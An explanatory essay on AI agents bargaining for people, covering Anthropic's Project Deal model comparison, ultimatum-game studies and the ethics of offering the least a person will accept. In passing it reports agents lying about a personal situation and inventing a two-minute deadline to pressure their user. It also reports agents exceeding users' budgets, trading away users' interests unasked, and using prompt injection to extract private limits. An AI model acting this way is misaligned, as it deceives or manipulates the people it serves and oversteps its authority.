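Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, an all-Opus one, and participants didn't learn which it was until after the survey. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

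Because Haiku was assigned at random, differences between Haiku and Opus users in the mixed markets probably came from the model rather than from the people or their belongings.

### What the stronger model was worth

Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item across markets, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The median price was $12, so each difference is about a fifth of a typical price.

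The gaps were sometimes much larger. One employee's agent sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Much of that difference was already in the asking prices. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down.

In the negotiation that ended at $65, the bike buyer's agent said at the start that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer really would have paid $100. At $65, each gains $35. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $62, so the seller's share of the surplus falls from half to 11%. Many people would refuse 11% in an ultimatum game, where they can see what the other side keeps,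 but a seller who sees only the $38 for a broken bike may be quite pleased.

The blogger dgallitelli, who summarises Anthropic's technical appendix, gives average prices for each pairing of models:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

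Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers 30% more than Opus buyers did. But each row covers a different mix of goods, which probably explains why Haiku sellers appear to get slightly more from Opus buyers than Opus sellers do. The comparisons of identical items are better evidence. Anthropic points out that they may still overstate the gap if Opus agents were also better at finding keen buyers or cheap sellers.

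By these counts, the average Haiku user sold about two things and bought about two, so the worse prices cost each of them roughly $10. The loss from missing deals is harder to estimate. Weak agents may leave good trades unmade, since the mixed markets averaged 182 deals and the all-Opus markets 209. But the two all-Opus markets differed by more than that, with 186 and 232 deals. Haiku users may have made fewer deals simply because Opus users got to the best items first.

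The market was small, the stakes were low, and the volunteers were colleagues, one of whom asked for an agent that would be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Strangers with more money at stake might exploit a weak agent more. But a better agent gains nothing where prices are fixed, and the trade publication Practical Ecommerce doubts that better agents would earn online sellers much more. Anthropic sells the models it compared, so it has a commercial interest in the result. According to dgallitelli, Anthropic neither registered its analysis in advance nor released the data.

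### What the participants noticed

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Twenty-eight of them had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of the 28 ranked their Haiku results higher.

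Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Seventeen of the 28 people preferred their Opus results. If 70% of all such people preferred Opus, a test this small would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. Satisfaction ratings were also 0.22 points higher for Opus on a 7-point scale, and the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.7.

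The fairness scale may also have hidden some complaints. Suppose 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 meant unfair to the buyer. A Haiku user who thinks they sold a bike too cheaply and overpaid for a lamp might rate the first deal 3 and the second 5. Their average would be 4, the same as for someone with no complaints.

But a survey that misses a gap because the survey is small or badly scaled is still a poor safeguard, and this one had advantages that few companies could match. The participants worked at an AI company and saw their results from all four markets before they answered, whereas an ordinary customer sees only one result. The experiment's price records for the same people showed the gap clearly.

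People probably judged each price against their own limit and, as in Kahneman and colleagues' surveys, against a rough idea of the normal price. If you tell your agent that you would take $30 for a broken bike, an offer of $38 will seem fine.

If a regulator counted a deal as fair whenever both sides rated it fair afterwards, the bike might pass at both $38 and $65, and the side with the better agent could take the $27 difference. A company could move its prices towards each customer's limit and still meet the standard, as long as the ratings stayed level.

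Surveys are still good for finding out whether an agent is pleasant to use or buys things people don't want. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake he would almost certainly notice. Surveys are less good at catching lies, because people who never read the conversation don't know what their agent said. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely said it had just moved into a new place.

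Comparing prices would be a better check. A marketplace could rerun a sample of its finished negotiations with a stronger agent on one side and publish the average difference in price. If the seller's price rose from $38 to $65 in the rerun, the weaker agent had cost that seller $27. This would work best where both users have already told their agents their limits, as the Anthropic employees did. The other side's agent would also have to behave as it did the first time, and results would vary by chance, so one rerun would be weak evidence of what a particular seller lost.

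### Telling the agent to be tough

The results give little sign that people can make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain aggressively. About 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining, according to dgallitelli. Anthropic found that this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on what they paid as buyers. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for the higher asking prices, the advantage was about $1 and not statistically significant.

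That adjustment may remove part of the effect it was meant to measure, because setting a high asking price as an anchor is an ordinary way to bargain aggressively. But the aggressive sellers could equally have owned better things. Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison wasn't randomised, unlike the comparison of models.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which employees from six offices had agents trade books for them. The researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on Financial Times coverage, says that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. By contrast, MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better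 outcomes in a negotiation competition at MIT.

An instruction such as "be aggressive" is also vague, because it doesn't tell an agent which price to refuse. More precise instructions might have more effect, but they may not override all of a model's tendencies. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, some companies' models tended to favour sellers and others to favour buyers, and these tendencies persisted when the researchers stopped telling the agents that delay was costly.

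In the book swap, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that every participant would get something, 凤凰网 reports. Most people would probably approve of this at an office book swap, but they might not if the agent were selling their car. An agent should at least ask its user before accepting a worse deal to benefit others. It may also misjudge what its user is giving up. After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings matched their users' on 61% of pairs of books, where guessing would match 50%.

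### Simulated shoppers with budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, played both sides, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. Weaker buyers facing the same seller got between 3.0% and 5.1% off and paid 1% to 2% more overall. The gap was larger for sellers. Weak sellers facing DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer gave discounts of 11% to 17% and took in 7% to 14% less money than the strong seller.

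Zhu and colleagues describe this as lost profit, but their figures compare the prices buyers paid, so the percentage loss of profit must have been larger. If an item costs a seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The comparison uses only 39 sales, with an average payment of about $1.4 million, so the homes dominate the result.

In Project Deal, a weak agent cost buyers and sellers about the same, but here the seller's model mattered far more, possibly because only the sellers knew the wholesale cost. A strong seller can use that knowledge to hold firm on price, while even a strong buyer doesn't know how far the price could fall.

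Some agents also broke their instructions by agreeing to prices above their user's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did this in about 12% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in about 6%. It happened mostly when the budget was low, so the risk fell mainly on the people who could least afford to overspend.

Generous budgets caused a different problem, because many buyer's agents accepted the first price that fell within the budget. Discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents told the seller their budget when the seller asked, and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. A shopper who authorises $600 for a $500 phone could pay $520. A separate program that blocks any payment above the retail price would prevent this, even if the model had agreed to it.

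These were mostly models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models make fewer such mistakes. The strongest models in Liang and Xu's tests never accepted a loss-making contract. Better models may stop making these mistakes, but the price gap may remain because it depends on how good an agent is compared with the one it faces.

### Would it help to ask the user first?

A human check would have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard. It would have helped the bike's seller less, because a seller with a $30 minimum would probably have approved a $38 offer.

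An agent may also pressure its own user with false urgency. In one negotiation over firewood, food and water from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent recommended a deal to its user and threatened to finalise it unless the user objected within two minutes, a time limit it had invented. The deal was worth 21 points to the user, against 5 for no deal, so accepting was sensible. But the user wanted two or three bundles of firewood and was getting two, and the agent had privately considered holding out for the third. A user with two minutes to decide is less likely to tell the agent to try for a third bundle.

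According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is considering how often agents should check with their users, and has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while caring about a fair outcome. Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. The document would be more useful if it included a target as well as a limit. A seller who wrote "I expect about $60 and would take $30" could then get a warning about a price of $38.

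### Is a better negotiator unfair?

People have long hired negotiators of unequal skill. Someone with a good estate agent may get more for a house, and few would say the buyer was cheated. If unequal skill alone made a bargain unfair, almost every bargain between a novice and someone with experience would be unfair. An Opus agent that got $2.68 more by asking a higher price and conceding less didn't have to mislead anyone.

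Some advantages aren't skill in this sense, though. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, 凤凰网 reports, an agent tried to get the other to reveal private information by prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message to try to make the model reading it follow them. Tricking the other side's assistant into revealing their limit is dishonest, whether a human negotiator or software does it.

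Choosing a cheap negotiator is also different from being given a weak one without knowing it. Someone who hires an inexperienced lawyer usually has some idea of what they are getting. The Haiku users didn't know what they were getting, and nobody warned them that the other side might have a better agent. Anthropic needed this secrecy for its experiment, but a company selling agents to the public doesn't. It could tell users how the prices its cheaper agent negotiates compare with those its better agent gets.

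Few people would hire a professional to haggle over a $12 purchase, but an agent can do it every time, so small losses can add up. A household that made 200 such purchases a year and overpaid by $2.45 on each would lose $490. If better agents cost more, poorer households would overpay most often.

Without an AI agent, many people would have no negotiator at all. Vaccaro says that capable models could give professional bargaining skill to people who never had the time to learn it or the money to hire someone, or could strengthen the position of the well-off if they are the ones who use the best agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could do a lot to reduce the power of online platforms over their users, but leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing inequality. Project Deal can't settle that question because everyone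 in it bargained through an agent. A third group bargaining for themselves would have shown whether Haiku users were worse off than they would have been without an agent, or only worse off than colleagues with a stronger model.

The same paper lists two remedies that others have proposed: providing a baseline service so that everyone has a reasonably good agent, and letting agents deal only with agents of similar ability. Matching agents by ability would protect a weak agent's user from lopsided deals, but it would also shrink the market open to them. In the mixed markets, Haiku users would have lost access to everything Opus users were selling, about half of their colleagues' belongings. A baseline service wouldn't shrink the market, but somebody would have to pay for it and keep it up to date.

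Another option is to make haggling skill matter less. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and considers auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. In one common type, each buyer submits a secret bid and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A buyer's agent then only has to bid the most its user would pay, which a weak model can do as well as a strong one. This might have worked for the ruby, which several people wanted, but it would do little for a broken bike with one interested buyer.

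## How people respond to low offers from an AI

The people in Project Deal couldn't turn down a bad price, because their agents had already accepted it. Someone who haggles with a shop's chatbot can refuse, so a company that wants its agent to offer as little as possible needs to know when people will do so. If people accept worse offers from a program than from a person, the company could earn more by having a program make the offers. For example, if the bike's buyer insists on 25% of the $60 surplus when the seller is a person but would settle for 15% from an AI, the most the buyer will pay rises from $85 to $91.

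Researchers have studied how people respond to low offers from an AI, mostly with versions of the ultimatum game, and their results conflict. Some found that people refuse an AI's low offers less often than a person's, some found the opposite, and some found no difference.

### An experiment with three chances to agree

In March 2026 Fu and colleagues had 78 people at the University of Osaka, mostly students, play ten rounds of a bargaining game. In each round, two players divided 100 points, each worth 40 yen. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused it, they made a counteroffer, which the first player could accept or answer with a final offer. If the second player refused that too, both got nothing.

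Points lost value with each stage of delay, and they lost it faster for the second player. A point kept its full value if the players agreed at the first stage. At the second stage it was worth 0.6 of a point to the first player and 0.4 to the second, and at the third stage 0.36 and 0.16.

Working backwards from the last stage gives the deal that two purely selfish players would reach:

1. At the third stage, the second player would accept next to nothing, so the first player could keep all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.36 = 36.
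2. At the second stage, the second player must therefore offer the first player 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. The second player keeps 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
3. At the first stage, the first player only has to match that 16. So the first player offers 16 points and keeps 84, and the second player accepts.

One group of 26 people bargained with each other. A second group bargained with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive the agent's points. A third group bargained with the same agent under a different payment rule. Half the time they got what they had earned themselves, and half the time they got what an agent in the same role had earned from another participant. Points they gave to the agent might therefore be paid to another person, and 24 of the 26 later said they had known this.

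### What people offered and what they accepted

| | Facing a person | Facing the agent | Facing the agent when a person might benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that people received | 102 | 129 | 126 |
| Share of those offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
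| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Hardly anyone played the selfish strategy. Only two of the 390 opening offers people made were as low as 16. But people were less generous to the agent than to each other, and the chance that another person would get the agent's points made little difference to their average offer.

People's lower offers to the agent averaged 38 points, close to the least it would reliably accept. When the researchers separately tested each possible offer on the model 100 times, it accepted 30 points 62 times and 38 points 98 times. People facing the agent were also somewhat more likely to say they had tried to find the least the other side would accept, though in groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

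The agent was instructed to earn as many points as possible, but it opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds rather than trying to find the least that people would accept. When the researchers asked the model to explain such offers, it mostly discussed strategy and seldom mentioned fairness. It explained one offer as an attempt to "make acceptance attractive while keeping a strong share for myself". Participants had predicted more generous offers from it.

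Fu and colleagues call any offer below 50 unfair, so in practice they tested how people respond to offers of 40% of the total. People accepted such offers about as often from the agent as from each other. They accepted them noticeably more often when refusing might cost another person money. The payment rule in that case can't easily explain the increase. People's own choices determined their pay only half the time, so refusing cost them less on average, but they still refused less often.

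The result is based on few refusals: 18 when nobody benefited and 3 when a person might benefit. Each participant answered several offers, so a few people who refused repeatedly could account for the difference. The difference remained statistically significant when the researchers allowed for this, but less clearly so.

The second player could never gain by refusing 40 points, because even all 100 points at the second stage would be worth only 40. Each refusal was therefore either a protest or a mistake. Some were probably mistakes, because people accepted nearly all of the agent's offers in the later rounds. Their acceptance of low offers from other people rose much less. In the last five rounds, people were significantly more willing to accept a low offer from the agent than from a person, even when nobody would receive the agent's points. This change is not visible in the averages over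 all ten rounds, which are similar.

### Studies that point in different directions

Older experiments mostly found that people accept unfair offers more often from a computer than from a person. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, list four studies with this result and one from 2013 with the opposite result. The best known of the four is a 2003 study by Sanfey and others, who argued that a low offer from a computer is less insulting because no one intends it.

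A recent experiment found the same pattern with a much lower offer than the one in Osaka. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026), in *Lay Belief about AI and Its Decision-Making*, told participants they were dealing with either an AI or a person. The other side proposed to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give the participant 10, according to UCD Michael Smurfit Graduate Business School's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI*. TechRound reports that 49.2% accepted when they thought the offer came from an AI and 37.5% when they thought it came from a person.

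Vijayakumar and his co-authors attribute the difference to a belief that AI is rational, which leads people to respond in a more calculating way. In two earlier studies, they found that people expect AI to decide by reason and humans by emotion. In the game, participants' belief in the AI's rationality statistically accounted for their greater willingness to accept. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only that belief, because people who think AI is rational may differ in other ways.

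Two other studies found less tolerance of AI. In a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, people refused low offers from an AI more often than those from a person, and reported more negative emotions after the AI's offers. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, contrast this with Sanfey's result.

The other study, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), is the largest of the experiments on refusals. An early version of ChatGPT made decisions for real participants, who received the money. About 1,900 people stated the least they would accept out of 10 units, once for an offer from a person and once for an offer from ChatGPT. The average was 4.12 for a person and 4.17 for ChatGPT. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, the same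 as if five in every 100 people had raised their minimum by one unit and the rest had not changed theirs. On the bike's $60 surplus, it would be 30 cents.

The difference in offers was larger. People offered 4.81 units to a person and 4.53 when ChatGPT would decide for the person, a similar pattern to the one in Osaka. Across the study's five games, people's reactions to the AI lowered earnings, and having used ChatGPT before did not significantly reduce that loss. When participants didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards people.

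Two studies found no general difference in how people respond to AI and human bargainers. In two experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people responded to offers from both AI and human partners, with no significant difference in either experiment. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people or tried to maximise its gains. But people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

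### Why the results might differ

The size of the offer probably explains part of the conflict between the results. In Osaka, people accepted about 85% of low offers whether a person or an AI made them, so an AI could not have raised the acceptance rate by much. Most people refuse an offer of 10% from a person, so the acceptance rate could rise far more when an AI makes that offer.

People's responses also depend on who loses money when they refuse. Buskens and colleagues' experiment suggested that people refuse low offers mainly to reduce the proposer's payoff. A program that keeps no money has no payoff to reduce, so refusing its offer achieves little. This would explain the older findings, at least where participants assumed that nobody would get the computer's share.

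When a person gets the AI's share, refusing an offer can punish someone again, but whether people want to do that may depend on who that person is. In Osaka, the possible beneficiary was another participant who had nothing to do with the offer, while in the ChatGPT experiment it was the person on the other side of the game. That could explain why people were more lenient in Osaka and slightly stricter with ChatGPT. A company that deploys a bargaining agent is more like the person in the ChatGPT experiment, because it chose the agent and keeps the profit. Customers might therefore be less willing to accept its low offers than the 97.6% acceptance rate suggests.

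Some evidence goes against this explanation. Dvorak and colleagues compared people who had deliberately delegated a decision to ChatGPT with people whose decision ChatGPT took over at random. Other participants were about equally considerate towards both groups, even though only the first had chosen to use the AI. But that measure combined several games, so it doesn't establish how people treat low offers in particular.

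People may also blame an AI less than they would blame a person. *AI-induced indifference*, which reports four experiments with 2,425 people, found this after unfair divisions of money and in other situations. It also found that people who had received an unfair share were less likely to pay to punish a different, human wrongdoer afterwards if the share had come from an AI rather than a person. If that happens outside the laboratory, unfair treatment by a company's agent could make people less willing to enforce fairness elsewhere.

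Changes in technology alone can't explain the conflicting results. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that offers from modern language models may provoke emotional reactions that offers from a simple computer in 2003 did not. This fits the results of Borthakur and Dvorak and their colleagues. But a 2026 paper by Vijayakumar and colleagues found more tolerance of AI, as the older studies did.

The way the researchers asked the question may also matter. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment stated one minimum for a person and another for the AI, which invites them to consider whether the two deserve different treatment. Vijayakumar's participants could only accept or reject a single offer, like a buyer in a shop. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference produced which result. A single experiment that varied both the size of the offer and the beneficiary would be more useful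 than another comparison of "AI" with "human".

### Haggling less with an algorithm

People can also respond to a low offer with a counteroffer. Shen and Jin found that people adjust their counteroffers less against an algorithm, which could cost customers money even if they refuse its offers as often as a person's. Suppose a seller asks $90 for the bike. A buyer might bid $60 to a human seller but $70 to an algorithm, assuming that the algorithm's price reflects good information about the market. If the two sides then split the difference, the buyer pays $75 to the person and $80 to the algorithm.

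Shen and Jin's participants only imagined making purchases, so they had none of their own money at stake. Fu and colleagues note that the effect was especially strong among participants from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. If the same is true of real customers, a shop could end up charging poorer people more without collecting any data about their income.

Both this finding and Vijayakumar's depend on what people believe about the AI. A buyer might accept $85 because the price seems to come from a neutral calculation, when the company had told its agent to look for the highest price the buyer would pay. That misunderstanding weakens the case that the buyer's agreement was informed.

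### What people think an AI should offer

Niszczota and Antoniou asked people about norms instead of observing their behavior. Across two experiments, 2,658 participants rated how socially appropriate various choices were, and could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer. The bonus encourages people to report what they think others believe.

In one study, 1,153 people in Britain judged ways of dividing £10 when the recipient couldn't refuse. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others that a language model had chosen it on a person's behalf. Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate. But people rated every split that favoured the model's user as less appropriate than the same split chosen by a person. For a split that gave the recipient £2, the rating was 0.17 lower on a scale from −1 to 1.

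The even split also scored 0.20 lower when the model chose it, so people were probably objecting partly to a machine making the decision, not just to low offers. A company couldn't remove that objection by raising its offers.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it is to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. They considered it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a language model than to refuse the same offer from a person. The only clear difference was that they thought it more appropriate to refuse offers of more than half when these came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike an agent being too generous with its own user's money. If an agent gives the other side £8 out of £10, its user keeps only £2.

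The study therefore offers little support for the idea that people should accept less from an AI. Participants also thought it was about as appropriate for a language model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse it directly, which suggests that consumers may use their own agents to turn down bad offers.

### Refusing an offer to train the AI

People may refuse more low offers when they think an AI is learning from them. In Treiman and colleagues' first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half of them from an AI and half from other people. Some participants read that their choices would train an AI they would encounter in a later session. These participants refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did.

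People who refused low offers while training an AI might simply have hoped for better offers later. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with more than 330 people and told one group that the AI they were training would face only other people. This group refused low offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups refused more often than people who weren't training an AI.

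The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam during each round, which the other participants didn't. The picture may have made them feel watched and so more eager to object to unfair offers. The researchers didn't explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess that refusing low offers would make it fairer.

Even with those doubts, the result complicates any attempt to measure the least that people will accept. Suppose 100 buyers would each take a bike at $85 if they thought only about their own purchase. If they knew that accepting would lead the seller's agent to raise its prices for everyone, some might refuse in order to protect later buyers. A company that doesn't tell people how it will use their answers may therefore measure a lower threshold than they would set if they knew.

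### What small stakes can show about markets

Most of these decisions involved very little money. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, an offer of $3 was worth 15 cents, and only if the computer picked that round out of 24 for payment, so refusing it cost about 0.6 cents on average. The Osaka offers were worth more. Forty points came to 1,600 yen, or about $10, but only one round in ten counted toward payment.

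Such experiments can still show that the label on an offer affects behaviour. Vijayakumar and his co-authors kept the offer at 10 cents and changed only who had supposedly made it, so the offer itself can't explain why more people accepted it from the AI. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for a mattress or a car.

People refuse low shares less often when more money is at stake, as the experiment in Indian villages found. Someone who turns down 10% of a dollar loses 10 cents. If the surplus on a car is $2,000, turning down the same share means losing $200, and far fewer people would do that to reject a low offer from a dealer's chatbot. Refusal thresholds from laboratory experiments therefore probably overstate how often customers would refuse a low offer on an expensive item. They may be a better guide for small purchases, such as the $12 items typical of Project Deal.

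Participants in these games also knew the size of the surplus, which customers seldom do. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that real customers would therefore refuse low offers less often than the participants did.

Participants in an experiment have to play with whoever the researchers assign them, but a customer who dislikes haggling with a program can leave before it makes an offer. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Erlei and others in which many people preferred a human opponent to an AI even though choosing one cost them money. A shop that counted only completed chats would miss the customers who left for this reason.

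The 10-cent offer would not have been the most profitable one in the experiment. An AI proposer that keeps 90 cents and has its offer accepted 49.2% of the time earns an average of 44 cents. That is more than the 34 cents a person would earn with the same offer, but less than the 50 cents from an even split that everyone accepts. The most profitable offer was probably between 10 and 50 cents. A company couldn't use any of these studies to determine the most profitable offer for its own customers.

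A shop with both human staff and a chatbot could learn more by assigning customers to one or the other at random and having both make the same offers in the same words. The clothing retailer's experiment varied how human its chatbot seemed but didn't compare it with staff. A new test should also count the customers who leave before they get an offer. It should check how many customers who accept an offer come back, because someone who takes a poor offer once may not do so again.

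## Should an agent offer the least a person will accept?

A company can learn how little people will accept from its agent's own deals, without laboratory experiments. In an invented example, an agent bargains with many people, one at a time, and makes each person one final offer. Each deal would create a surplus of $100. The company knows from its records how many people accept each amount.

| Offer to the person | People who accept | Agent's average gain | People's average gain |
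|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | $18 | $2 |
| $20 | 50% | $40 | $10 |
| $30 | 80% | $56 | $24 |
| $40 | 95% | $57 | $38 |
| $50 | 100% | $50 | $50 |

The best single offer is $40. The agent then keeps $60 in 95% of cases, so it averages $57 and people average $38.

Now suppose the agent can read each person's acceptance threshold and offers exactly that.

| Least the person will accept | Share of people | What they get from a single $40 offer | What they get when the agent reads their threshold |
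|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | $40 | $10 |
| $20 | 30% | $40 | $20 |
| $30 | 30% | $40 | $30 |
| $40 | 15% | $40 | $40 |
| $50 | 5% | nothing | $50 |

Every deal goes through, so the total gain rises from an average of $95 to the full $100. The agent's average gain rises to $74.50, while the average for people falls to $25.50. Of every 100 people, 80 get less than before, 15 get the same, and the five who would have refused $40 now get $50 each. Those five extra deals create $500, split equally between the two sides. The agent's other $1,500 in gains comes from the 80 people who get less.

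No agent can read people this well, but a company could profit from much rougher estimates. Suppose the agent offers everyone its estimate of the least they will accept, and the estimate is $10 too low for one person in ten and $10 too high for another one in ten. The agent still earns about $66 on average. But the people it underestimates refuse, so a tenth of the deals fail, the average total gain drops to $90, and people average only $24. A more careful agent would offer a little extra when it was unsure and lose fewer deals.

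Researchers already test agents on the kind of skill needed to find the least a person will accept. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, an agent knows only its own reservation price and must infer the other side's hidden traits from the other side's prices and messages. Some of the tests measure how much of the surplus the agent can extract.

### The case for allowing it

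The case for letting an agent offer the least a person will accept rests on four claims:

1. The person agrees to the offer.
2. The person is better off than they would be without a deal.
3. The agent owes it to its principal to get the best terms it can.
4. Human negotiators do the same.

Philosophers call the argument from consent and benefit the "non-worseness claim". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains it, if you have a right not to deal with someone, dealing with them can't be morally worse than not dealing, as long as you both consent, you both gain and the deal harms nobody else. Few people would blame someone for staying at home after a hurricane. If that person drives to the disaster area and sells generators at inflated prices, the buyers are better off, so it is hard to say why the seller deserves more blame.

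In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) argues that most people are wrong to condemn price gougers and that laws against price gouging are unjustified. In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice*, Zwolinski (2009) draws the more limited conclusion that the non-worseness claim supports the view that price gouging is permissible but doesn't show that price gougers are virtuous.

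A person's consent to a $10 offer means less if they don't know how the agent chose it. Someone who thinks $10 is the standard amount might refuse it if they learned that the last customer got $50. Treiman and colleagues' experiments suggest that some people who accept might also object to the agent learning from their answer.

A person who takes $10 instead of nothing is better off financially, but less clearly so by their own standards. If Fehr and Schmidt's formula is right, someone who can see the split is no more satisfied with the lowest offer they would accept than with no deal, because their dislike of getting less than the agent cancels out the money. Someone who can't see the split may be pleased with the $10, but only because they don't know that the agent kept $90.

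For most people in the example, the realistic alternative to a $10 offer is a $40 offer, but the non-worseness claim compares the $10 with no deal at all. That may be the right comparison for deciding how much to blame a company for one deal, but when choosing a rule, it makes more sense to ask what the company would do under a different rule. Zwolinski also says that we should judge price gouging against the institutions that could realistically replace it, and thinks that market prices do better. In the example, though, a company that couldn't read thresholds would offer everyone $40 rather than stop trading, and people would get $12.50 more on average.

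The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument for interfering in deals that benefit both sides. If the law stops a monopolist from charging an exorbitant price, the monopolist may charge a reasonable one rather than lose the sale. The argument fails in a highly competitive market, where sellers have no room to offer a better price, and it doesn't help the five people who refuse $40 but would have taken $50.

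A low offer may also harm other people. Each acceptance gives the agent evidence that similar customers will accept similar offers, and the non-worseness claim doesn't cover deals that harm third parties.

An agent's duty to its principal does little to justify offering the least a person will accept. If it would be wrong for a seller to do something in person, having an agent do it doesn't make it right. That duty is, however, a reason not to give away the principal's money without asking, as some agents did in Anthropic's book swap. A marketplace that wants agents to offer more than they have to should therefore set the same rule for all of them and tell their principals.

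Many people choose not to find out the least another person will accept, even when the information is free, although some negotiators do look for it, as car dealers do when they "qualify the buyer." In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2006) let proposers learn the smallest offer the responder would accept before making an offer. A proposer who cared only about money would look and then offer exactly that amount. A substantial proportion chose not to look. Most of those who did look refused to offer more than half the money, even when the responder insisted on more.

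Some proposers may have avoided the information because they didn't want to face a high demand, not out of kindness. As the experiment went on, more proposers looked at the information, and more used it to earn as much as possible. A company can build this behaviour into every agent from the start, whereas people may have to learn it.

Agents can also risk refusal more than people do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a trading game in which people aimed mainly for coordination and fairness. Programs that used Bayesian statistics to choose their trades captured the most surplus, even though their proposals were often rejected.

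The largest difference is scale. Someone selling one bike can test only a price or two, whereas an agent with thousands of customers can lower its offer to some of them and count the refusals. In the invented example, testing an offer of $30 instead of $40 reduces the agent's average earnings from $57 to $56 per person and costs the people an average of $14 each. A test on 1,000 people would therefore cost the company about $1,000 and the people about $14,000.

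### Deals that benefit both sides and are still unfair

Most philosophers who write about exploitation think a deal can be wrong even when both people agree to it and gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker would have died without it, but the seller has still taken unfair advantage. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that such a deal leaves the hiker better off than no deal would, but worse off than a fair one would.

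An even split of the surplus is a poor guide to fairness here. If the hiker values survival at $1 million and the water costs the seller almost nothing, the hiker already gets 99.9% of the surplus at a price of $1,000. The hiker would have to pay about $500,000 to split it evenly.

Wertheimer's own standard is the price the water would fetch in a competitive market, with both sides well informed and neither under undue pressure. John Locke proposed something similar in 1661. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with plenty, since that was the market price there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100.

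An agent that raises its price because it has worked out that one customer is desperate does the same thing as the anchor seller. One defence of price gouging after a hurricane is that generators are scarce and high prices may encourage people to bring more of them. That defence doesn't easily extend to the agent or the anchor seller, because one buyer's desperation doesn't make a product scarce.

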